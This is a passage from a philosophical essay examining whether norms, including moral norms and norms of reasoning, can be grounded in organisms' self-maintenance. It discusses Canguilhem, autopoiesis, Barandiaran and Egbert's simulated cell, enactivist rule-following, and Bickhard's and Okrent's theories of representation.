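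Even if McLaughlin is right about benefit and harm, we still need a way to get from what benefits a thing to what anyone, or any part, ought to do. A warm gut full of food is good for a tapeworm, but that gives a doctor no reason to leave the tapeworm there. It's also unclear why a thing's characteristic activity should determine what is good for it. Hurricanes are a standard example of self-maintaining systems, and they last longer over warm water. If "warm water is good for the hurricane" means only that the hurricane lasts longer there, the word "good" adds nothing. If it means more, we can ask, as G. E. Moore would have, whether lasting longer really is good. Corti adds that a theory that builds value into its premises may no longer count as explaining norms in natural terms.

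The most ambitious option is to base the norm on inner purpose. Kant described an organism as something in which every part is both an end and a means. If living things really have purposes of their own, their parts can fail to serve those purposes. But Kant held only that investigators have to judge organisms as if they had purposes. According to *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, some of his present-day successors keep to this cautious view, while others try to show that purpose is a fact of nature. The cautious view avoids Corti's objection, but only by giving up the claim that the norms exist regardless of what anyone thinks.

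Bich (2024), in *Organisational teleology 2.0*, treats the needs of survival as a fact of nature. He helped develop the organizational account of purpose, but now thinks the original version left no room for mistakes, because it distinguished only between a system that was alive, and so achieving its goal, and one that was not. Bich therefore adds regulatory control, meaning that some parts respond to conditions inside and outside the organism by changing what other parts do. Unlike a flame, an organism with this kind of control can switch between ways of keeping itself going, so it can switch to the wrong one and then correct itself. Bich concludes that living things not only have a goal but also pursue it.

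Making room for error is a real gain, but it probably does not answer Corti, whom Bich does not cite. Bich writes that organisms evaluate their circumstances, choose between courses of action and make decisions. Corti warns against this sort of vocabulary because it is mainly used for human action, where it brings in intentions and standards, while in the organizational account every such word has to be shorthand for some causal influence. Without the vocabulary, regulation is some parts altering what others do, which makes the organism last longer. A thermostat also alters what a boiler does. A defender will say that an organism's regulation, unlike a thermostat's, keeps the regulator itself in existence, but this reply appeals to mutual dependence again.

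Inner purpose still looks like the most promising basis for an ought, because trying to do something sets a standard of success, while merely lasting longer does not. But this view needs an account of why regulation counts as trying.

### Where norms begin, and what they preserve

Anyone who thinks that purposes are facts of nature has to say where in nature they start. In *Normativity, Autonomy, and Agency* (2024), Moss worries that purposes would come from nothing if they started with the living cell. He looks for their precursors in what he calls cooperativity, the tendency of matter to form organized structures together. His examples include ordered structures that he thinks form where water meets air, and the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, in which a chemical mixture organizes itself into regular patterns.

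The evidence about water is shaky, since Moss relies partly on Gerald Pollack's *The Fourth Phase of Water*, whose claims are highly controversial. But better evidence would not help the argument much. If the molecules in a mixture stop moving together, the pattern disappears, but it is no easier to see why it ought to have continued than why the sun ought to warm the sea. A gradual origin makes a cell's norms less mysterious only if the earlier stages already contain a little normativity, and molecules that move together don't obviously contain any.

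Moss has a more damaging complaint about what organisms preserve. On the organizational account, an organism's parts all serve to maintain its organization. Yet the account's defenders also say that organisms can adapt by shifting to a new organization. Moss asks what mechanism allows a self-maintaining organization to transform itself. He finds no answer in a 2023 essay by Virenque and Mossio, who say that an organism maintains a "more fundamental (and less contingent) identity" than its current state. He accuses them of wanting organisms both to preserve their organization and to change it.

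The charge of contradiction goes too far. A company can replace all its procedures by following a procedure for replacing procedures, and nothing prevents a cell from doing something similar. But such changes do raise a real problem for norms. A caterpillar in its chrysalis breaks down much of its body and builds a butterfly. This fails the standard of preserving the caterpillar's organization but meets the standard of preserving whatever continues from egg to butterfly. So we can't judge how well the caterpillar is doing until we specify what has to survive.

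Moss also objects that the account ties agency to "looking out for number one", when cells and organisms cooperate all the time. He cites research on bacteria that cluster together when their environment changes. A bacterium in a cluster might be maintaining itself, the cluster, or both, and what maintains one may not maintain the other.

### The honeybee's sting

A worker honeybee that stings a person usually dies, because her barbed sting stays in the skin and tears away from her body. Lewis-Martin, in *The Normativity of Group Agents*, borrows this example from Mog Stapleton and Tom Froese to show how members of a group can act for the group at their own expense.

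The first way to judge the sting is by what it does for the bee. Her body produced it, and using it destroys that body. In the terms of Barandiaran's model, she goes from viable to past saving in a moment. By this standard, it is hard to think of a worse failure, and a bee that flew away instead would have done well.

If the colony is what has to survive, then the bee that flew away is the one that failed. Stinging kills one worker among thousands, but it helps to drive an intruder away from the honey and the young. The colony also produced the sting, because the queen laid the egg and other workers fed the larva. The sting therefore helps to maintain the organization that produced it, as the organizational account requires of a functional part.

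The bee, the sting and the intruder are the same in both cases. Only the unit has changed.

A worker bee digests her own food, runs her own metabolism and repairs her own tissues, so she meets the organizational account's conditions about as well as any insect does. Perhaps she is still not a proper unit, and is more like a cell in a body. White blood cells die fighting infections, and nobody calls that a malfunction. But a white blood cell meets the account's conditions too, since cells are the standard example of a self-maintaining system.

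Bich's criterion of regulatory control doesn't settle whose survival counts either, because a honeybee and her colony both seem to meet it. Workers fan their wings to cool the hive when it gets too hot and shiver their flight muscles to warm it when it gets too cold. Each worker also regulates her own body's internal processes. Bich does think the criterion may rule out ecosystems, since nobody has shown that they regulate themselves in the required way.

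The selected-effects account does better here. If stinging spread because colonies with defenders left more descendants than colonies without them, then the sting's function is to defend the colony, whether the system being maintained is the individual or the colony. Proponents of self-maintenance objected that a standard based on ancestry does not belong to the organism, but they have not yet said which system their own standard belongs to.

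### Parents and offspring

The problem extends beyond bees. Semen does nothing to keep the male that produced it alive. It helps bring a new organism into existence, but that organism did not produce the semen. So if a functional part has to maintain the same system that maintains it, semen seems to have no function in either the male or the new organism.

The philosopher Craig Delancey concludes that there are two kinds of function, one for parts that keep an individual going and another for parts that help to produce a new part of the same type. Christensen and Bickhard instead say that semen helps maintain a larger system, the species. They count species, along with cities, as autonomous systems, and say that reproduction holds a species together. This fits their general use of the system as "the benchmark for norms". Delancey objects that species are unlike organisms in the relevant way.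 Saborido and colleagues agree, noting that species have no clear boundaries or stable form.

Their own unit, the parent together with its offspring, is smaller. Their argument starts from the fact that no organism stays the same for long. It replaces its materials, grows, gets injured and ages. If each stage were a separate system, nothing would ever maintain *itself*, because a heart beating today would be maintaining tomorrow's system, which would be a different one. The stages count as one system because each passes its organization on to the next through a material connection. Parents do that too, because offspring grow from material that was once part of their parents. So parent and offspring make up one self-maintaining organization that outlasts the parent, and semen helps to maintain it. Whether to consider the individual or the pair is "only a question of 'zooming'", and depends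 on what one is trying to explain.

Choosing the scale of description to suit what one is trying to explain works quite well for functions. Lungs make a visible contribution within seconds and a stomach within days, so there is no obvious reason why semen should not take a generation. For norms, this flexibility is a problem. A Pacific salmon stops eating, swims upriver, spawns and dies. This is fatal neglect by the standard of the individual fish, but a success by the standard of the fish and its young together. If the choice of scale depends on what one is trying to explain, so does the verdict on the salmon, yet the organizational account was meant to provide standards that don't depend on us.

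A defender can reply that both verdicts are objective. The salmon fails relative to one system and succeeds relative to another, just as a town can be north of one city and south of another. That's a fair reply, and it is enough for biology. But it doesn't establish which system's standard anyone ought to follow.

Zooming out also has no natural stopping point. The offspring have offspring, and an unbroken material connection links every living thing to its earliest ancestors. If passing on an organization through such a connection is enough to make one system, then a tapeworm and its host belong to the same very old system. Saborido and colleagues could refuse to zoom out that far on the grounds that it would explain nothing, but then the choice of unit again depends on the explainer.

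### Companies, tumours and the witness

Lewis-Martin extends the organizational account to businesses, political parties and universities. Their structure remains as members come and go, just as a cell's structure remains as its molecules are replaced. The structure and its surroundings determine what the group needs to survive. An action is good for the group if it takes it further from failure. A business that finds cheaper labour is therefore doing well by its own norms, even if the workers suffer.

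Groups can also adopt norms from their members. A fast food chain might close on Sundays because of its founders' religion, or a clothing company might pay more for ethically sourced materials. On Lewis-Martin's account, a group can keep such norms only as long as it can afford them, and is always under pressure to drop them.

This is plausible as an account of why companies behave as they do. But Lewis-Martin also calls the exploitation of workers unjust, and the injustice can't consist in a threat to the company's viability, because exploitation may not threaten it. Consistency raises the same problem. Herlinde Pauer-Studer argues that a firm which claims to respect workers' rights, and then moves production to countries where it can ignore them, undermines its own coherence as an agent. Lewis-Martin answers that the firm may carry on perfectly well as long as it makes money. This is a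 good answer about firms, but it creates a problem for anyone who hopes to derive norms of reasoning from viability, because it implies that if a firm ought to be consistent, the reason isn't that inconsistency would destroy it.

One suggestion for identifying whose survival counts from the facts about self-maintenance alone is to choose the most tightly integrated system. This would favor a body over a company, whose staff also have lives outside it. But a single cell is arguably more tightly integrated than a body, so the same test would favor the cell. When a human embryo forms its fingers, the cells between them die. Their deaths are failures by the standard of the cells' own survival, but it is hard to believe that this is the standard that counts.

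Another suggestion is to exclude units that live at the expense of something larger. Saborido and colleagues count it as an advantage of their account that it gives no function to cancerous traits, because these harm the organism. The organism is the obvious unit in that case. But a tumour can cause the body to grow blood vessels that feed it, and the vessels and the tumour then keep each other going. The tumour's dependence on a body it did not make doesn't rule it out as a unit in its own right, because a tapeworm is such a unit and depends on a host's body in the same way.

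People can also choose whose survival counts. A soldier may care more about his regiment's survival than his own, and a mother more about her child's. But the ought then depends on the choice, so someone who chose differently would get a different ought.

Whether the witness ought to lie depends on whose survival counts. If it is his body's, he ought to lie. The ruler's government, of which he is a subject, is also a self-maintaining system, and it may need the lie too. A community in which people can trust each other's testimony might last longer if he refused, so counting the community's survival may give the answer most people think is right. But anyone who chooses the community for that reason must already know what is right, and did not learn it from facts about what keeps the community going.

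## Setting and following norms, from Canguilhem to a simulated cell

A seed in a packet needs water to grow but can do nothing to get any. Even if its needs amount to a standard, the seed does not act on that standard. Such needs are not enough for step 2 of the argument from self-maintenance to morality, which requires the organism both to set a standard and to follow it.

Barandiaran and Egbert credit this distinction to Georges Canguilhem, a French philosopher who trained as a doctor. In 1966 he expanded his 1943 medical thesis into the book *The Normal and the Pathological*, adding essays that compare organisms with societies. He held that an organism is normative mainly because it sets norms, and secondarily because it can be judged by them.

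### Health as more than staying alive

Canguilhem denied that the normal is the average. He repeated the physiologist Claude Bernard's joke about a colleague who collected urine at a railway station used by people of all nations, and thought he could now analyse the average European urine. Such an average doesn't describe any particular person. An average condition can also be unhealthy, as rotten teeth are in a town where most people have them. And someone far from the average can be healthy. Napoleon's pulse was reportedly about 40 beats a minute, when 70 is typical. Canguilhem thought that 40 was normal for Napoleon if his heart met the demands he made on it at that rate.

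Health, though, requires more than meeting today's demands. In one of Canguilhem's examples, a nanny with low blood pressure does her job well and learns of her condition only when she feels ill on a holiday in the mountains. Nobody has to live in the mountains, he adds, but it is better to be able to. Similarly, people can live normally with one kidney, but not if they lose that one too. This is a good answer to the puzzle of the dead kidney whose partner has taken over its work: the patient may be doing well now, but has lost a reserve.

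Canguilhem defined health as the capacity to tolerate departures from one's usual norms and to set new ones when conditions change. People who move to the high Andes make more red blood cells over the following weeks, and a count that would be abnormal at sea level becomes normal for them. On this view, an ill body still has norms, but they work only in sheltered conditions. The neurologist Kurt Goldstein, whose work Canguilhem drew on, treated soldiers with brain injuries who kept their surroundings rigidly in order and could break down when that order was disturbed.

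This standard is more demanding than survival. Two people may be equally likely to live through an uneventful year, though only one could get through a bad bout of flu. An organism can also do badly by this standard without dying.

But which changes of conditions should a healthy organism be able to cope with? A trout can't live on land, but that doesn't make it ill. For people, Canguilhem could start from the patient's experience, since he thought medicine exists because people feel ill. Bacteria can't report feeling ill. He held that even an amoeba prefers some things and rejects others, but it isn't clear what "prefers" means for an amoeba.

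In his later essays, Canguilhem was careful not to treat a society as a large organism. The parts of a body can keep to a rule without anything representing it, as when the pancreas regulates blood sugar without consulting a target. In a society, somebody has to think of a rule, write it down and get others to apply it, as engineers and officials did when they standardized railway gauges. Some people therefore set norms for others, who may object. He had argued in a 1955 lecture that the aims differ as well. Everyone knows what curing a sick animal would achieve, but people who agree that their society is unjust may disagree completely about what a just one would look like.

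On Canguilhem's view, the ruler who orders the witness to lie is a particular man acting for his own purposes. We would miss this if we described the state as a living body and the order as its way of regulating itself. Canguilhem's view also implies that an account of how organisms set norms does not automatically extend to the norms of a court.

### Degrees of doing badly

Canguilhem described what a healthy organism can do. In the 1970s, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela partly explained what kind of system can do it with their concept of autopoiesis, or self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces the components that keep it running, including its own boundary. The norm for such a system, if it has one, is to keep producing itself.

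Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, pointed out that self-production is an all-or-nothing norm, because a system either produces itself or doesn't. A cell with a week's food and a cell with ten minutes' food both produce themselves, so by this norm they are doing equally well. The norm also doesn't distinguish between two disturbances that a cell survives, even if one nearly killed it.

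Di Paolo added adaptivity, a system's capacity to detect that it is drifting towards the limit of its viability and to counteract the drift. On his definition, a system that is close enough to the limit must:

1. distinguish changes that take it towards the limit from changes that take it away;
2. slow down or reverse the changes that take it towards the limit.

Barandiaran and Egbert imagine a cell that bursts above 57°C because its reactions then produce waste faster than it can get rid of it. At 55°C, the cell is in trouble if it is warming but not if it is cooling, and we can't tell which just from the fact that it is alive. An adaptive cell would respond to the warming, for instance by swimming somewhere cooler. Features of the surroundings thereby acquire a value for the organism, which Di Paolo calls sense-making. Sugar, for example, is food only in relation to an organism that can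 digest it, such as a bacterium.

Barandiaran and Egbert complain that the definition is too vague to measure. They ask how close to the limit is close enough, and how to define the speed of the drift. Another difficulty is that a cell cannot find the limit by crossing it, because it would die. So a cell that responds in time must be responding to something that goes along with danger, such as heat, and one has to explain why it responds to that. Natural selection is the obvious explanation. Defenders of self-maintenance can accept that selection produced the mechanism, as long as the norm itself depends on the cell as it is now.

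### What makes something an agent

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), built these ideas into a definition. An agent is a system that meets three conditions:

- **Individuality:** its own processes, and not an observer's choice, mark it off from its surroundings.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** it changes the terms on which it and its surroundings affect each other.
- **Normativity:** it makes those changes in line with a norm that its own organization generates.

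Individuality applies fairly easily to a bacterium. It makes its own membrane and enzymes, and each of its processes would run down without the others. By contrast, a gas in a bottle has only the shape the bottle gives it.

Asymmetry is harder, because any two things that interact affect each other. Barandiaran and colleagues consider defining the agent as the side that supplies the energy, but a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind and is still acting. They also consider defining it as the side that changes first, but this fails too, because someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it do much the same thing for most of the way down. The diver, however, used their muscles to change the situation from standing on rock to falling through air. Similarly, a bacterium that stops swimming straight and tumbles changes which water it will meet next.

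The shaking of a person with Parkinson's disease comes from the person's own body, but it is not an action because it does not answer to any norm. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the warmth meets a need that the kitten's own body sets, but the mother is the one acting. The bacterium meets the normativity condition because its movement is tied to the processes that keep it alive.

At least some bacteria meet this condition. Barandiaran and colleagues specify a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism. In the usual picture of *E. coli*, surface receptors detect sugar and control the swimming, whether or not the cell is getting any nourishment. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open what to say about such behaviour, which helps the organism but, like a reflex, runs independently of the rest of it. This is a large omission, since *E. coli* climbing a sugar gradient is the field's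 favourite example.

The definition is also wider than its examples suggest. It does not mention metabolism, so a system could in principle be an agent without being alive, and a living thing could have norms that don't concern survival. Barandiaran and colleagues suggest that habits and patterns of brain activity may sustain themselves and so generate norms of their own. A defender could now say that perhaps the witness is maintaining an honest way of life at his body's expense. But a smoker's habit also sustains itself, by producing the craving that leads to the next cigarette, and by that habit's norm, lighting up is a success. Since both maintain themselves, we would still need some other reason to favor the witness's honesty over the smoker's habit.

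### A cell made of equations

The definition requires an agent to act according to norms set by its own conditions for survival. Barandiaran and Egbert built a simulation to show what that could mean. Most earlier modellers had either set the limits of viability by hand and studied how a simulated animal could stay inside them, or let the limits arise from simulated chemistry but left out behaviour.

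Their simulated cell has two quantities. *A* is the concentration of chemicals that help to make more of themselves, and stands for the whole metabolism. *F* is the concentration of food. There are two processes:

2*A* + *F* ⇌ 3*A* (metabolism turns food into more metabolism, and the reaction can also run backwards)

*A* → waste (metabolism decays)

With the values they chose for the reaction rates, *A* changes over time like this:

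d*A*/d*t* = −0.45*A*³/6 + *FA*²/2 − *A*

The middle term is growth, the cubed term is the backward reaction, and the last term is decay. With food held at 1.4, the tipping point is at about *A* = 1.76. A cell that starts above it, at *A* = 2, grows at a rate of 0.2 at first and stops growing at about 7.57, where the backward reaction has become strong enough to prevent further growth. If the cell starts at *A* = 1.5 instead, it shrinks, at first at a rate of about 0.18, until nothing is left.

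With too little food there is no tipping point, because every cell dies. To find out how much food is too little, look for levels at which *A* stays constant. Apart from *A* = 0, these are the solutions of

0.075*A*² − 0.5*FA* + 1 = 0

This has a solution only if *F* is at least about 1.09. If the food stays below that, the cell dies however much metabolism it starts with.

Barandiaran and Egbert chose a reaction that would give the cell two stable states, living and dead, but the reaction itself determines the line between the cells that will live and those that will die. Different chemistry would put that line somewhere else. In this sense the cell's organization sets the norm.

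The line separates the viable region from the precarious and terminal regions. Barandiaran later used all three in his account of malfunction. Nothing can save a terminal cell, because the food can increase only so fast, perhaps limited by how quickly it can pass through the membrane.

Next, Barandiaran and Egbert let the cell swim on a flat surface where food is most concentrated at one point and thins out in all directions. The cell moves in a straight line at constant speed. Every hundredth of a time unit, it measures the change in food concentration since the last check, with a random error added. If the result is zero or more, the cell keeps going. Otherwise it tumbles into a random new direction and swims that way for at least a tenth of a time unit.

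Barandiaran and Egbert show typical runs of three such cells, each starting at a different distance from the peak and lasting 500 steps. One cell drifts slightly the wrong way, then turns towards the food too late to avoid the terminal region, and dies. Another starts out precarious, heads the right way for a while, wanders off, and turns back in time to become viable. It then strays out of the viable region and returns. They count both of its detours as mistakes. The third cell also survives.

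Three runs show what can happen, not how often. To map the possibilities, Barandiaran and Egbert replaced the tumbling cell with one that always heads straight for the peak. Its distance from the peak is *x*, and it obeys

*F* = 2e^(−*x*²) and d*x*/d*t* = −0.1*x*

so it slows down as it arrives. Take a cell with *A* = 5 at a spot where *F* = 1. If it stayed there it would die. By swimming, it reaches food of 1.09 in about 0.7 time units, and its metabolism dips to a little over 4 before recovering. Now start a cell where *F* = 0.1. It swims just as directly, but needs about 8 time units to reach the same level of food, and by then it has almost no metabolism left, however much it had at the beginning.

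Barandiaran and Egbert call the part of the precarious region from which swimming can save the cell "adaptive", and the rest "futile". The cell that starts at *F* = 0.1 is in the futile region, but by their definition it is still following the norm. They define norm-following as behaviour whose effects correlate positively with the normative field, which is the increase in food that each precarious cell needs. The cell swims towards the food, but too slowly to survive. A cell that swam away from the food would be going against the norm.

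This improves on "stay alive" because it separates doing the right thing from succeeding, so a cell can do the wrong thing and still recover.

### Following a norm blindly

The simulated cell's swimming depends only on *F*, so it would swim the same way whether its metabolism was flourishing or collapsing. This usually meets its metabolism's needs because more food is always better in the model. Barandiaran and Egbert admit that such a cell follows its norms "blindly", and ask whether it is an agent. It probably isn't by the definition that Barandiaran had helped to write four years earlier. Barandiaran and Egbert concede that one self-sustaining reaction may be too little for individuality, and that a cell driven entirely by the food around it lacks the kind of asymmetry the definition requires.

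A blind cell can even follow the norm by luck. If its food sensor is broken and it tumbles at random, it will occasionally swim straight to the peak, and its path will correlate closely with the normative field. Barandiaran and Egbert require the system itself to drive the movement, which rules out a cell carried along by a current but does not clearly rule out one that swims to the peak by chance.

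They also deny that the normative field affects the cell. The field consists of facts about what would happen to the cell if the food changed at various rates, and nothing in the cell's current state corresponds to those facts. The norm therefore doesn't help explain why the cell turned left. This should disappoint anyone who hoped biology would show how a norm can cause a body to move.

Barandiaran and Egbert propose to fix this by connecting the swimming to the metabolism. A cell could tumble when *A* falls, whatever the food sensor registers. They had already modelled cells of this kind with Di Paolo, and experimenters have found many species of bacteria whose swimming depends on their metabolism, including *Campylobacter jejuni*, a common cause of food poisoning.

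This would help with the lookalike chemical that triggers a bacterium's sugar detectors without feeding it. A cell guided only by its detectors would swim up the gradient and starve. If falling metabolism made the cell tumble, it would eventually leave. Its own condition would then be part of the reason it changed course, which would bring it closer to acting on a norm than a cell that can't detect its own condition. It would still be responding to its metabolism rather than to the norm, though perhaps responding to such a norm involves nothing more.

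### Beads in oil and broken shells

Other researchers have looked for norm-following in even simpler systems. Benjamin De Bari, James Dixon and their colleagues study metal beads in a shallow dish of oil under a high voltage. In under a minute, the beads link up into a branching tree that reaches the wall of the dish. The tree moves towards places where charge has built up, changes shape to get round obstacles, and repairs itself when damaged. An observer who couldn't see the power supply might well think the tree was foraging.

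The beads did not need an added steering mechanism like the one Barandiaran and Egbert gave their cell. The same tendency seems to build the tree and move it, because building and moving both bring the beads into arrangements that dissipate electrical energy faster. This makes it hard to say that the tree maintains itself. If the beads could dissipate more energy by falling apart, that tendency would presumably break the tree up. The experimenters also supply the voltage, the oil and the dish, which do much to sustain the tree.

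Terrence Deacon, an anthropologist who works on the origins of purpose, describes a hypothetical chemical system, the autogen, that has the opposite problem. It contains chemicals that speed up one another's production. A by-product of their reactions assembles itself into a shell, as the proteins of a virus do, and the shell traps the chemicals before they can drift apart. If something breaks the shell, they spill out, start reacting again and build a new one. Each process keeps the other from running to exhaustion, so an autogen has a much better claim than the tree to be maintaining itself. But it does little besides rebuild. It can't seek out better surroundings or respond differently to slightly worse ones.

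In the simulated cell, the norm and the steering mechanism are too weakly connected. The beads steer without a clear self to steer for, and the autogen, which has something like a self, does not steer. One way to combine their strengths is to let a simple gradient stand in for the norm. An organism can't measure its own viability, which depends on too many things, but it can respond to something that usually accompanies viability, such as sugar for a bacterium. The steering would count as the organism's own if its self-maintenance also controlled how it used the gradient, as in the cell that tumbles when its metabolism falls.

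This seems a sensible account of how simple organisms manage. It also implies that a need with no stand-in cannot guide behavior. People have no sense that detects radiation, so someone can receive a lethal dose of it without feeling any urge to leave. Every stand-in can also mislead, which raises the question of what makes sugar a stand-in for survival rather than simply what the bacterium is after.

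### Whether a lone organism can break a rule

Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo (2015), in *Enactivism, action and normativity*, think that better models would not help. They object to enactivism, the school of thought that includes Di Paolo and Barandiaran and explains the mind by how living things maintain themselves and interact with their surroundings. Enactivists say a bacterium can set and follow norms on its own. Heras-Escribano and colleagues argue that norms are social, so only a creature that belongs to a community can follow one.

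Their argument comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A teacher trains a pupil to add, using numbers below 1000. When the teacher then asks for 1000 + 2, the pupil answers 1004. The pupil insists that he is going on as before, because he took the rule to be "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, and so on". Every example he has seen fits that rule. If following a rule only meant acting in a way that fits some interpretation of it, the pupil would be right, and so would a pupil who answered 1007. Following the rule would then be no different from thinking that one is following it.

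Heras-Escribano and colleagues think that sense-making puts every organism in the pupil's position. Each organism responds to its surroundings according to the significance it gives them, and nobody else is there to correct it. They conclude that, on the enactivist account, an organism cannot make a mistake.

Heras-Escribano and colleagues rule out norms that only one creature could ever apply, but they accept that someone can follow a norm alone. Robinson Crusoe can name the trees on his island and use the names consistently. A woman who keeps spilling milk can solve the problem by herself by turning the carton round. These cases count because other people could in principle understand what Crusoe and the woman are doing and judge whether they are doing it correctly.

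The simulated cell seems to pass that test. Anyone with the equations can work out what it needs and check whether it swam the right way. The cell can also make mistakes. Because of random error, its food reading sometimes goes up when the food has gone down, and the cell then swims on when it should have tumbled. The reading is the nearest thing the cell has to how matters seem to it, but the move is a mistake because of the cell's metabolism, which does not depend on the reading. So the charge that enactivism leaves no room for error fails against this model.

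The pupil's case causes more trouble in another form. The cell's swimming fits both the norm "stay viable" and the norm "get to where there is more food". Nothing in the model can settle which one the cell is following, because more food is always better there and the two norms never conflict. In a world with lookalike chemicals, both would conflict with a third candidate, "trigger the detectors". Barandiaran and Egbert pick viability because the cell would not exist without it. That is a reason to care about viability when we explain the cell, but it doesn't show that the cell is following that norm rather than one of the others. A cell that tumbled when its metabolism fell would give them a better case, since it would leave the lookalike behind.

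Heras-Escribano and colleagues also require a rule-follower to be able to realize that it has made a mistake. A two-year-old who repeats a swear word isn't breaking a rule of politeness, because the child doesn't know there is anything better to say. The simulated cell has even less to go on than the child, because it detects only the latest change in food. Even a cell guided by its metabolism would only correct its course, without realizing that it had made a mistake. No model of this kind could settle whether such a correction should count as a realization, because both sides could agree on every equation and still disagree about what "realization" means.

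Heras-Escribano and colleagues say that people learn to recognize mistakes by being brought up in shared practices, after which they can correct themselves alone. This is surely right about how children learn arithmetic, but as an account of where all norms come from, it faces an obvious difficulty about the first community. Before anyone could train anyone else, somebody had to treat a piece of behaviour as a mistake without having been taught how. If no creature in a community could do this untaught, the community would be no more able to recognize mistakes than one of them alone.

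There may be something in between. *Animal Normativity* (2019) sets out two modest accounts of what norms could be for animals other than humans. One draws on the philosopher Hannah Ginsborg, who thinks a creature can have a sense that its response fits the situation before it grasps any rule. On the other, some animals have simple thoughts about how things should be or what to do. Either account would allow an untrained chimpanzee to find something wrong, and so help to explain how the first communities got started, but it is hard to see how either could apply to a bacterium.

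Barandiaran and colleagues accept that some norms begin in society, but say that individuals have to internalize them before they can act on them. Heras-Escribano and colleagues reject this requirement. They borrow Wittgenstein's story of people who each have a box that nobody else can look into, and who all call whatever is inside a "beetle". The boxes could hold different things, or nothing, and people would still use the word in the same way. Heras-Escribano and colleagues argue that an inner copy of a norm would likewise make no difference to how people follow it. This counts against the idea that we find out what a norm requires by looking inward. But enactivists need only claim that something changes in a child who learns to add, and the argument doesn't rule that out.

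Their other main objection is that facts alone cannot ground a norm. They say that calling a move correct evaluates it rather than describes it. This objection holds against the model because the model consists of descriptions, and someone who did not care whether the cell lived could understand Barandiaran and Egbert's labels for the regions just as well. The objection is similar to Corti's complaint about inferring what a system ought to do from what it needs, and adding behaviour to the system does not remove the problem.

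Even if enactivists are right about bacteria, they still have to explain why the pupil is wrong to answer 1004 when he adds 2 to 1000. His body is working well, and the answer doesn't threaten it. Heras-Escribano and colleagues point out that counting isn't made correct by its role in keeping someone alive. If the pupil lived among people who never used numbers above 1000, he might follow his odd rule all his life without harm, but he would still be wrong about 1000 + 2.

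## From successful action to norms of reasoning

Step 3 of the argument moves from the norms of living things to norms of reasoning. The best place to start is with beliefs that guide action, because mistakes in them can be fatal. An animal that is wrong about where a cliff ends may die, whereas the pupil who answers 1004 is not harmed by his mistake. A reasoner ought to believe what is true, go by the evidence and avoid contradicting herself. If creatures that ignore these norms tend to die as a result, a false belief might be a kind of malfunction, like a kidney filtering too slowly.

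### How a frog can find out that it was wrong

Most attempts to connect belief with biology rely on natural selection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, these theories hold that what a mental state represents depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it, and proponents generally understand those functions as selected effects. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* gives the example of vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for different predators. If the function of one call is to guide behaviour to suit the presence of a leopard, the call is true if a leopard is there and false if not.

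Bickhard objects that no animal has access to its ancestors' history, so on this theory an animal could never detect its own mistakes, and so could never learn from them. A selectionist may reply that what makes a call false is a separate question from how the monkey finds out. But Bickhard thinks a creature can find out that it is wrong only if it has some access to what it was representing. An old sceptical argument makes this look impossible for anyone, because checking a representation against the world would require stepping outside oneself to compare the two.

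Bickhard's own theory, interactivism, holds that norms, and then representation, emerge from processes that must interact with their surroundings to persist. It gets round the sceptical argument like this:

1. A creature that can do several things has to select one of them.
2. To select well, it needs some internal indication of what it could do now and how that would turn out.
3. Each indication anticipates an outcome, and the outcome depends on what the surroundings are like.
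4. If the surroundings are not like that, the anticipation is false.
5. If the creature acts on a false anticipation, it ends up in a different state from the one it anticipated, and it can detect the difference.

The last step compares two states of the creature itself, so it doesn't require a standpoint outside the creature. Bickhard (2016), in *Inter- and En- activism*, uses the example of someone who wants a beer to illustrate why a creature needs indications of which actions are possible in its current situation. Opening the fridge is a good idea in a kitchen, but it isn't an option in a forest.

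Suppose a frog's eyes and brain go into state A when they face a certain kind of scene, such as one with a fly on the left. On Bickhard's account, A by itself only sorts scenes into those that produce it and those that don't, which he calls contact. It does not yet represent a fly. A gains content when it sets up an indication that flicking the tongue to the left will end in eating. If the frog flicks and misses, the failure shows that the indication was false.

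This improves on a standard that only an observer can apply. It also goes further than the simulated cell, which corrected its course without having anticipated anything. But the frog can't tell from a failed flick whether the fly moved, the aim was bad or there was never a fly. And a frog that swallows a lead pellet may get just what it anticipated. If it anticipated nourishment, the anticipation was false, but the frog may have no sign of this for hours. If it anticipated only swallowing, the anticipation was true, although a frog that ate nothing but lead pellets would starve. So even on Bickhard's account, a creature's anticipations can be true while its behavior is killing it.

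### From a lion's purposes to its reasons

The philosopher Mark Okrent starts from purposes. An iron bar responds to water vapour by rusting, and does so more reliably than a lion responds to a buffalo. We say only the lion perceives, because its responses help it to reach a goal. Okrent (2010), in *Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons*, describes a lioness who crouches in the long grass if the buffalo is upwind of her. If the buffalo is downwind, crouching probably won't conceal her, so she may circle round it instead.

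Okrent draws two notions of a reason from this. There is a reason for an agent to do something if doing it would help to achieve one of the agent's goals. The agent has a reason *of its own* if doing it would help if its surroundings were as it perceives them. A lioness who is mistaken about the wind therefore has her own reason to crouch, although there is no reason for her to crouch. An animal can thus be reasonable and wrong at once, which is a large part of what norms of reasoning require.

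Okrent thinks that a wasp acts for goals but not for reasons because, unlike the lioness, it cannot adapt to new conditions or correct its mistakes. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his 2007 book, *Rational Animals*, he takes the content of a desire to be the goal of the action it explains, and the content of a belief to be the conditions under which the action would reach that goal. Animals don't need language for any of this. Hurley similarly argues in *Making sense of animals* that they can occupy "islands of practical rationality", where they have reasons for acting in particular contexts without full conceptual abilities.

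The reviewer doubts whether these beliefs are real. Okrent sometimes treats beliefs as states animals have, and sometimes as part of a strategy people use to explain what animals do. If they are only part of the strategy, the lioness's mistake about the wind exists only in our explanation of her. Bickhard makes the same complaint about every theory of this kind, and adds that such theories don't explain the beliefs of the people who use the strategy.

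Okrent also argues that perceptions must be mostly accurate. Something can act for a goal only if it mostly succeeds, because "the price of persistent failure is death". An agent's actions depend on how it perceives its surroundings, so if most of its actions succeed, most of its perceptions must fit the facts.

Okrent argues that only creatures with goals can act on principles. He is replying to followers of Kant, who hold that real reasons come from principles, which only language users can represent. On his account, people can act on a principle only if they can put it into words, and using words correctly requires a community whose members correct one another by reward and punishment. But he holds that nothing counts as a reward for a creature that doesn't want or need anything.

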